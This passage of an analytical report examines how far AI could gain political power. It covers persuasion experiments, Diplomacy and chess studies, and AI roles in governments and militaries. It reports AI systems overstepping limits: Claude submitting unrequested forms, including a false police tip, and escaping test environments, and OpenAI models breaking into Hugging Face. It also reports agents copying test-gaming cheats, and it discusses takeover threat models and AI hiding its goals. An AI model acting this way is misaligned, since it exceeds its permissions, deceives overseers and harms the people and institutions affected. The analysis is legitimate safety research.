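In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025 (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), more than 2,000 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, and describes such shifts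 as durable. The shift across all participants was a couple of points, according to Scientific American. The researchers found effects in three countries, and chatbots that listed facts were more persuasive than ones that told stories, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results might differ in real campaigns.

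### Faster than the debating champions

By 2026, AI could persuade people better than the best human debaters could, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

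The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After eight hours of this, they were still 4.1 points behind. Across 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found no one who was reliably better than the AI.

The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did as well as the coached debaters. So word for word it argued about as well as a champion, and its advantage came from writing more. Listeners were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and both were associated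 with about the same amount of persuasion.

This advantage is real but narrower than what Bostrom calls "social manipulation". It may shrink in a meeting or on the telephone, because people can't take in speech much faster than a human can produce it. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared by then.

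### From opinions to acts

A ruler needs people to act, and experiments on behaviour have had rather different results from those on opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), AI models asked nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions, with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

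How much a conversation changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it gained, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach. Packing a conversation with information was the best approach for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting existing sympathisers to act in this way is what political scientists call mobilisation.

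An AI that wanted power for itself would have few sympathisers to mobilise. It might do better in an army full of angry officers, though it would then be helping them do something they already half wanted to do.

The last of the experiments against human experts, on charitable giving, had a similar result. An AI and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had previously collected more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a fundraiser. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

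Signing a petition takes a minute, and the pound was a windfall. Joining a mutiny is far riskier because the penalty for choosing the losing side is so large. The officer in the earlier coup example, who stood to gain 1 or lose 3, would join only if the chance of success was above 75%.

If a conversation with the AI doubles how much the officer wants the coup to win, from 1 to 2, the threshold falls to 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. An officer who thinks the coup has a 50% chance of succeeding will still stay in the barracks, even after agreeing with everything the AI says. To get the officer to join, the AI would have to change what the officer expects other officers to do, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI can do that.

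Secrecy adds to the difficulty. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of people who began by opposing a statement supported it after talking to the AI, against 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Suppose an AI approached 20 officers privately and did equally well, and half of those it failed to convince reported the approach. The chance that nobody reported it would be

(1 − 0.52 × 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

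Even with a 90% success rate, it would be only 36%. If an officer reports a human conspirator, the conspirator goes to prison. An AI writing anonymously might carry on, but the government would know that someone was trying to turn its army against it.

Voting is much closer than joining a plot to what the experiments measured. It is secret and takes little effort, and a candidate can fail to persuade nearly half the voters and still win office. A persuasive AI therefore looks more useful for electing a human than for recruiting plotters.

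### Getting the conversation to happen

In nearly all these studies, the researchers paid people to talk politics with a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

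Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Converted to votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points, but the 1-point effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The hidden version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity explains only part of its failure to persuade. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others, so passing remarks are probably a weak form of argument.

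Users also rated the hidden persuader as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the study. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. A system that argued hard enough to influence people might therefore lose users and some of its persuasive effect.

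This result is reassuring about secret instructions in popular chatbots, one of the simpler forms of hidden loyalty, but less so about close elections, which even one percentage point can decide. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept the intervention weak. They told the chatbot to mention basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, and they changed only its instructions, while a company could train a model to persuade. If people consulted an AI about every vote, it would not have to wait for a relevant topic to come up.

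### Taking orders from a machine

The best-known experiments on obedience are those of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the 1960s had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Milgram varied the set-up many times, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 volunteers, 43.6% of whom went to the highest voltage. Obedience depended on how legitimate the experimenter was, how firmly and consistently he gave orders, how far away he was, and whether other people in the room were refusing. Milgram didn't test whether a cleverer experimenter would have got further, so the results can't rule that out. But they do show that the same experimenter was obeyed or defied depending on his position, as Weber would have expected.

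Polish psychologists have since tested whether people obey a humanoid robot. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human, and that people worked more slowly and less well under the robot. In a version of Milgram's experiment in which the robot ordered the shocks, two people in each group withdrew, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*.

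A machine can get people to obey, even when the task looks cruel, and the robot didn't need to be brilliant to do it. But scientists had put it in a university laboratory, and participants could reasonably assume that the university backed its orders. The result supports the worry that people will hand authority to machines far more than the idea that a machine could win authority by itself. The poorer work also matters, because a ruler who gets only grudging compliance has to spend more on supervision.

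### Alliances in a game of Diplomacy

Keeping an ally for months is harder than persuading a stranger for ten minutes. The usual test of keeping allies is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each run a European power before the First World War. The players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret, and reveal them all at once. Agreements are not binding, but players need each other's help to get far.

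In 2022 Meta built CICERO, which combined a language model with a planning system to play the game Diplomacy. It guessed each player's beliefs and intentions from the conversation, planned moves that would benefit both sides, and wrote messages proposing them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

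Much of that success probably came from good tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that CICERO wins most of its games, but concludes that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. Among other things, it still lacked consistency between what it told its allies and what it then did. An ally that plans well is worth having even if it communicates clumsily, so CICERO's record somewhat supports the view that competence attracts partners. The league was also anonymous, and players who took CICERO for a person trusted it as they would a person.

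CICERO's builders designed it only to play Diplomacy. By 2025 general chatbots could play the game too, though rather badly. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small language model. OpenAI's o3 usually built up a large army while staying on good terms with the other players, which is hard because a growing power normally frightens its neighbours. When the researchers banned negotiation, o3 outscored a Chinese model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points. With negotiation allowed, its lead was only 0.65, which could easily be chance. Negotiating didn't help the stronger player pull ahead, perhaps because its agreements constrained o3 more or because Kimi-K2 gained more from having some.

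These opponents were weak and both models are now old, so the scores matter little. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues more generally that much of this research records who won and neglects how the players negotiated. It would help to know whether strong models persuade reluctant allies or pick allies who would have agreed anyway.

Diplomacy also leaves out the hardest part of taking over a government, which is gaining control of a country in the first place. Every player starts as a recognised ruler whose fleets obey orders and whose public never strikes, so the game tests only foreign policy.

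### Chess with missing pieces

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to get a feel for how much skill could make up for an AI's lack of soldiers and money. Titotal, a casual player, played Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, with some of the engine's pieces removed. By the standard rating formula, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. Titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish was missing its queen, and the results were about even when it was missing two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed some 50 games to get a single win.

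titotal's method at queen odds was to avoid blunders and swap pieces at every opportunity, until the extra queen was nearly all that was left. The conclusion was that a large enough advantage in resources beats any amount of skill, and that people who liken humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster forget to ask who has the extra queen.

Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test, though. It chooses moves on the assumption that the other side will play perfectly, so when it is losing it doesn't favor moves that would confuse a human. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed to versions of another engine, Leela, that train against a model of strong human players. These versions set traps that people fall into and avoid simplifying the position. Even without its queen, such an engine easily beats players of titotal's level.

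The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played the chess engine Leela in 2025, and a commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* noticed that he was frustrated by how it avoided trading pieces. Leela has kept improving since. In March 2026 its operators offered $300 to the first strong player to win a series of 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters tried and only one, Jeffery Xiong, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

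Humans do much better against a chess engine when they have more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games, with at least 90 minutes a player, between Leela and opponents ranging from good club players to international masters. Playing without a rook and at its usual fast pace, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, but its performance rating was nearly 600 points lower than in fast games at the same odds. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the engines, estimates that in slow chess an international master would break even with an extra rook and a strong grandmaster with an extra knight. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem played at 97% accuracy or better, as measured by another engine.

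The chess evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than it did after titotal's first games. Skill can overcome a bigger handicap than those games suggested, particularly skill at predicting human mistakes, which counts as intelligence on the definition used here. Having more time helped the defenders most, and having a simple plan came second.

It's hard to say what playing without a rook would correspond to in politics. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules never change. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the cleverer side in the real world. But the AI's handicap could be far larger than a queen if every army opposed it while it still relied on people for electricity. A commenter replied that a clever AI wouldn't let anyone discover the contest until it had already won, so the outcome depends a good deal on whether people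 would notice early.

An AI facing an army might also persuade some soldiers to change sides, while a chess engine can't win over its opponent's pieces. But the Leela engines had played more than a million odds games by December 2025, so their developers could learn from many failures. A plotter who fails can't start again from the same position. An AI could practise in simulations, but those would only be as good as its model of the people in them.

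### How cheating spreads between agents

Karnofsky's argument depends on huge numbers of AI copies working together, and the best recent evidence on how agents influence each other comes from experiments on cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to game the test, which the instructions forbade.

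When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw them still cheated.

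Vaid's network experiment most closely resembles a large population of AI copies. Vaid linked 256 agents so that each saw the code of six neighbours, without any marks of approval, and planted one agent that always cheated. Over the next rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

These agents were copies of one model with the same training and instructions, yet most stayed honest while others cheated. Their behavior depended on what they had just seen. Copies may be more alike than people, but that alone doesn't make them act together. The habit of cheating also didn't last. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only written notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed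 the rule on the next problem.

A shared plan would require much more than this. Each agent that cheated got its own code past the test, whether or not other agents cheated. Agents can copy one another's cheating without sharing a goal. Agents plotting a takeover would have to do different jobs in the right order and keep the plan secret. Some would have to fail at their immediate tasks for a later gain. Vaid's agents did none of this, and the experiments gave them no reason to.

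Behavior also varied between models, which matters for the idea that rival companies' systems would join forces. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI, so this isn't a fixed trait of Claude models.

Warnings from honest agents sometimes stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when a cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In their written reasoning, they often used the fact that the cheat had been accepted as an excuse.

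That last result may be the most useful one for this subject. The agents deferred to whatever the system seemed to approve, even against their instructions and their colleagues' objections. Someone who controlled the approvals in an office full of such agents could get them to do a great deal without persuading them of anything. An AI might have that control if people let it grade the agents' work.

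### What a laboratory cannot stage

No ethics committee would let researchers test whether an AI could talk a garrison into mutiny, so experiments will continue to measure acts that require little effort from people with little at stake. We can't infer how hard it would be to win over a general from how easily an AI gets people to sign a petition, even with larger samples.

The experiments also differ from politics in ways that make AI look stronger. Participants had agreed to talk, heard nobody arguing the other side, and faced no consequences if the AI lied. In a real campaign, opponents can use the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have equally persuasive AI, influence may pass to the companies that supply it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue. Those companies already have offices, lawyers and owners, so some people would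 gain power over others before AI gained any.

Other differences make AI look weaker. The persuaders and their listeners were strangers, and most met only once. People usually become followers over a longer time, through favours, shared risks and kept promises, and some already feel strongly attached to AI systems they have talked to for months. In the longest of these experiments, users talked to a chatbot for twelve weeks, and during the last eight it slipped remarks about basic income into the conversations. A trial in which an AI openly helped people for a year and then asked them for a significant sacrifice would tell us more, but nobody has run one.

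## AI systems already working in and around governments

Outside the laboratory, AI systems already have devoted users, official titles and a place in military planning. These cases have no control groups, and governments keep many details secret. But the stakes were higher than in any experiment, and we usually know who gave the orders, who obeyed them and who could switch the system off.

### Users who wanted their model back

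The campaign to save GPT-4o is the closest thing so far to a long trial of people's attachment to an AI. OpenAI put the model into ChatGPT in May 2024. Many users liked its warm and often flattering manner, and some described it as a friend or partner. When OpenAI abruptly replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #keep4o and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, the company promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

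In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users signed petitions and filled the live chat with protests during an interview with the chief executive, Sam Altman. This time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that was probably several hundred thousand people.

The campaigners probably won in August because many of them were paying customers and OpenAI lost little by giving way. By February there were fewer of them, and OpenAI faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. In selectorate theory's terms, they no longer belonged to any coalition the company's leaders needed.

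These users wanted the older model even though GPT-5 was more capable. They valued its manner and their history with it, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily attract more devoted followers. Their attachment also lasted longer than most of the changes of opinion in the persuasion experiments. But GPT-4o wasn't giving them orders, and there is no good evidence that it organised the campaign. Supporting it, by posting messages and signing petitions for example, required little sacrifice. So did the mock funeral that about 200 people held in San Francisco in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had retired.

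A model that asked such people for money or help might get a lot of both. But it would still run on its developer's computers, and the developer could withdraw it, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT through an ordinary product decision.

### An AI minister and an AI adviser

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on the government's website for public services. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the state's information agency created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later raised it to ministerial rank. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the promotion in September 2025 and said Diella would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

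Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, so a program cannot be one. The president's decree avoided this problem by making Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The opposition called this arrangement unconstitutional. Even if it is valid, any legal authority Diella exercises belongs to Rama. Officials were supposed to hand public tenders over to Diella in stages, but as far as is publicly known, it has not awarded any contract by itself.

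In December 2025 the heads of the agency that built Diella were put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. This accusation is against people, and nobody has shown that Diella rigged anything. But it exposes a weakness in Rama's original promise, because the officials who choose a program's data and write its instructions can take bribes even if the program can't. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Rama and the agency have been in charge of Diella, and either could switch it off.

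Rama has since described Diella more modestly. In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he called it an instrument for making public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

Diella's small share in government doesn't seem to have grown after a year, though Hume might have expected it to. The House of Commons grew powerful because its members wanted more authority and kept asking for it, but as far as anyone can tell, Diella has no ambitions. The office might be more dangerous if a future government put a more ambitious system in it, since Albanians would already be used to an AI holding the post.

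In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates government announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The system analyses proposals and gives technical advice, but it has no vote. Ministers make the formal decisions, give the orders and can ignore its advice.

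The system's influence is harder to judge because outsiders don't see its advice. Even if we learned that ministers followed the advice 95% of the time, it might simply match what they already wanted to do. We would need to know how often ministers who first held a different view changed their minds after receiving the advice.

### Candidates with a human on the ballot

Several people have tried to get an AI elected or put one at the head of a party, and in each case a human was legally responsible.

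| Candidate or party | Human behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "AI mayor", Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda, who stood for mayor | About 9% of the vote, last of three candidates |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | A group of artists | Too few supporters to get on the ballot |
| AI Steve, Brighton, Britain, 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman who stood for parliament | 179 votes |
| VIC, Cheyenne, United States, 2024 | Victor Miller, a library worker who stood for mayor | About 3% of the primary vote |
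| Path to Rebirth, Japan, 2025 | Koki Okumura, a doctoral student assisting the AI leader | No seats in that year's Tokyo assembly or upper house elections, both held before it chose an AI leader |

None of these systems has decided anything for a public body. Path to Rebirth said that its AI would decide matters such as how to share out resources, and would not dictate its members' politics. Miller went furthest, promising to let VIC make every decision if he won. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could hold the office, which was why Miller himself was the candidate. VIC ran on OpenAI's technology, so it depended on a company in another state. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down the tool for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to find another way to run VIC.

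These were mostly stunts or art projects using fairly weak models, so the low vote counts are weak evidence of how a far better system would do. The campaigns do suggest how an AI might get into office without any change in the law. If a human candidate promised to sign whatever the AI proposed, won, and did so, officials would obey the human's signature. The AI would then govern for as long as the human kept the promise, which voters couldn't enforce.

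### Approving targets in Iran

Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, has been much more closely involved in the use of armed force than any AI minister or candidate. It lets officers plan strikes in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it condenses hours or days of work into minutes and takes in some data from language models such as Claude. American forces used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

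Reports conflict on Claude's role in military targeting. According to The Next Web (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. But in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Claude may have summarised intelligence that other software turned into a list. If so, the two accounts differ mainly over what counts as generating a target.

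On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Reported deaths range from about 120 children to 175 people, the figure given by Defense One (2026). The building had once been part of a military base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, which found that intelligence maps didn't show the building's conversion to civilian use. The school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that the likely cause was human error rather than new technology. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that the strike was not necessarily planned with Maven's Claude-powered tools.

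Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, because the company couldn't see how the military used it. But he believed the military had kept to the principle that "a human makes the final decision". Critics quoted by the Arms Control Association worry that human approval could become "a mere formality".

Both could be right, because an officer can have the authority to refuse a strike without being able to tell when to refuse. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so ten officers checking them around the clock would each have about 14 minutes per target. Planners prepare many of the opening targets before a war, so the checking may have been less hurried. But more time would not have helped without better information. Semafor reports that public sources showed a school on the site, and that satellite images showed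 new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

Human approval can give people real control over targeting software and still provide almost no protection against errors in its database. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 mistakes, ten made by the software and ten already present in old records. Reviewers who catch nine of the ten software mistakes, but rely on the same records, will stop nine of the 20 strikes that should not happen. Even if they caught all ten, they would stop only one more. To stop the rest, somebody has to check the records against another source.

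In Iran, commanders gave the orders, soldiers carried them out, and any officer who approved strikes could presumably have stopped one. The Maven software influenced what the commanders saw, which gave it a share in running the military, but soldiers acted on its suggestions because officers had approved them. Nobody would have fired if the same suggestions had come from an unknown computer, however good they were.

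People with formal authority have struggled to find out what happened. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit the defence secretary's travel money until he released the investigation into the strike. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings. The public therefore can't tell how much the officers checked, which is the most relevant fact for judging whether they were in control.

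### What happened when Anthropic said no

The Pentagon was using Claude in Iran a day after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using it. The Pentagon had six months to phase it out. The administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts over the company's limits on military use, and also designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

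Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling blocked the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). At the time, observers expected the government to fight the decision, and a narrower case was pending in another court.

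Anthropic could refuse its customer's terms, but it needed a judge to protect it from the consequences. Claude's abilities made it worthwhile for the customer to argue with the company, but did not give Claude any say in the dispute.

Lin also found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. This is mildly reassuring, because sabotage by a supplier is close to what Davidson and colleagues fear from hidden loyalties. But she was judging the government's reasons for acting against one company, so her ruling isn't evidence about whether the Pentagon could detect a hidden loyalty in a model.

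### Two models withdrawn by letter

On 12 June 2026, between the Pentagon's ban and the court's ruling on it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

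The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. In late June the department let some trusted partners use the models again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

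The legal basis for the June order was uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as an unprecedented use of export law, which raised the question of whether the government may decide who uses an AI system. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). When the controls ended, Fox Business could not establish why officials had changed their minds (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

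Anthropic still obeyed the department's order at once. Its staff carried it out, and two of the most capable AI systems in the world were unavailable to the public for 19 days. Weber would have recognised this as legal authority, since the company complied with an office that appeared to have the right to give the order and left the arguments for later.

This is good evidence that cognitive ability doesn't automatically give an AI any power to resist a government. It's much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that wanted to stay switched on, because there is no sign that either model tried to. The government could also go through Anthropic, which hadn't published the models' weights, the files needed to run them. If it had, anyone could have kept using copies on their own computers, and a letter to Anthropic couldn't have recalled them.

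Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline in a day, whereas the Pentagon was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude eight months after Trump's order. Claude didn't resist in either case, but people at the Pentagon had built their work around it. This dependence fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. However, the Pentagon could still have switched Claude off if it had been willing to accept the disruption.

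### Forms that nobody asked for

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken actions it shouldn't have on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms and got around data restrictions, among other things. The company considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

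On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later.

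Another test model submitted 20 applications for American visas, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

None of this really counts as power. The police form and the visa form were open to the public, so Claude had about the same access as anyone else, and no official did anything because of what it wrote. But if the site had forwarded the tip, a detective could have spent a day following it up without knowing or caring how intelligent its author was. Public offices act on many documents because they arrive in the right form. An AI could therefore direct a little of the state's work without anyone trusting it, until the office noticed and changed its procedures.

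The White House's new AI task force responded by telling companies that they must report and fix such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as the task force's first "action". The task force's statement named no penalties. As with the June order, the government seems to have expected companies to comply because it had told them to.

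### When models took access for themselves

In July 2026, AI models got much further into a private company's systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network, but it didn't know which model was responsible. About a week later, OpenAI said its own models had done it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their hacking ability.

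The models gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, agents in OpenAI's tests had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their evaluations. The incident also led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which Claude had got out of the test environment, Fortune (2026) reports. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a company that runs millions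 of tests would expect dozens of such incidents.

These intrusions support the expectation of an AI takeover more than anything Diella or Maven has done. People gave Diella its title and Maven its data, whereas OpenAI's models used their own skill to get into Hugging Face without its owners' permission. The intrusions also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in limiting what a system may do, because a limit existed and failed. However, OpenAI had made failure more likely by removing safeguards and telling the models to look for weaknesses.

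In Bales's terms, the models gained "power to" do things inside Hugging Face but very little "power over" anyone, since no employee took orders from them and the company could shut them out once it noticed. An intruder in a ministry's network could do more. It might alter payments or records and so direct some of the ministry's work, which would be a kind of institutional control. That control would probably last only until a clerk or a citizen complained that something was wrong, and it would not extend to the helicopters and rifles that Steckler was responsible for.

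Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own hardware. This supports Cotra's argument that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI. It also shows a drawback of relying on a few suppliers, since their rules can block defenders as well as attackers.

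The June restrictions could not have prevented the breach. The government had asked OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6, but OpenAI itself was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. Controls on release don't cover what a company does with its models internally, and the most capable systems are usually the internal ones.

### Why this restraint may not last

No AI system is known to have tried to take control of a government. This is only weak evidence that AI systems don't want power, because by Carlsmith's reasoning, an AI that wanted power would probably not try to take it while it expected to fail.

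Suppose we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a particular system has far-reaching goals of its own. If it had them, there would be a 20% chance of its giving itself away within a year, and if it didn't, it would never appear to. After a year without incident, the chance that it has such goals is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The quiet year has lowered the estimate by only two percentage points. A more capable system might be better at hiding its goals, which would make a quiet year even weaker evidence.

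The systems in these incidents also didn't always respect limits. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. OpenAI's models broke into another company, apparently to do well on a test. The harm was limited partly because the tasks were small and nobody had connected the models to anything more dangerous. A model that behaved the same way while working in a tax office could do more damage, even if it had no aim of taking power.

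The public also learned about most of these events because a company reviewed its own records and disclosed them. Philadelphia police had the false tip on file for nearly three months without knowing that a machine had written it. Reporting rules depend on developers noticing what their models do, so they would be of little use against a system that could also hide its actions from its developer.

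## Surveys on accepting AI rule, and forecasts of takeover

Albania's prime minister gave Diella its title without asking voters. Pollsters elsewhere have asked people whether they would let an AI govern, and the answers depend heavily on how much authority the AI would have.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

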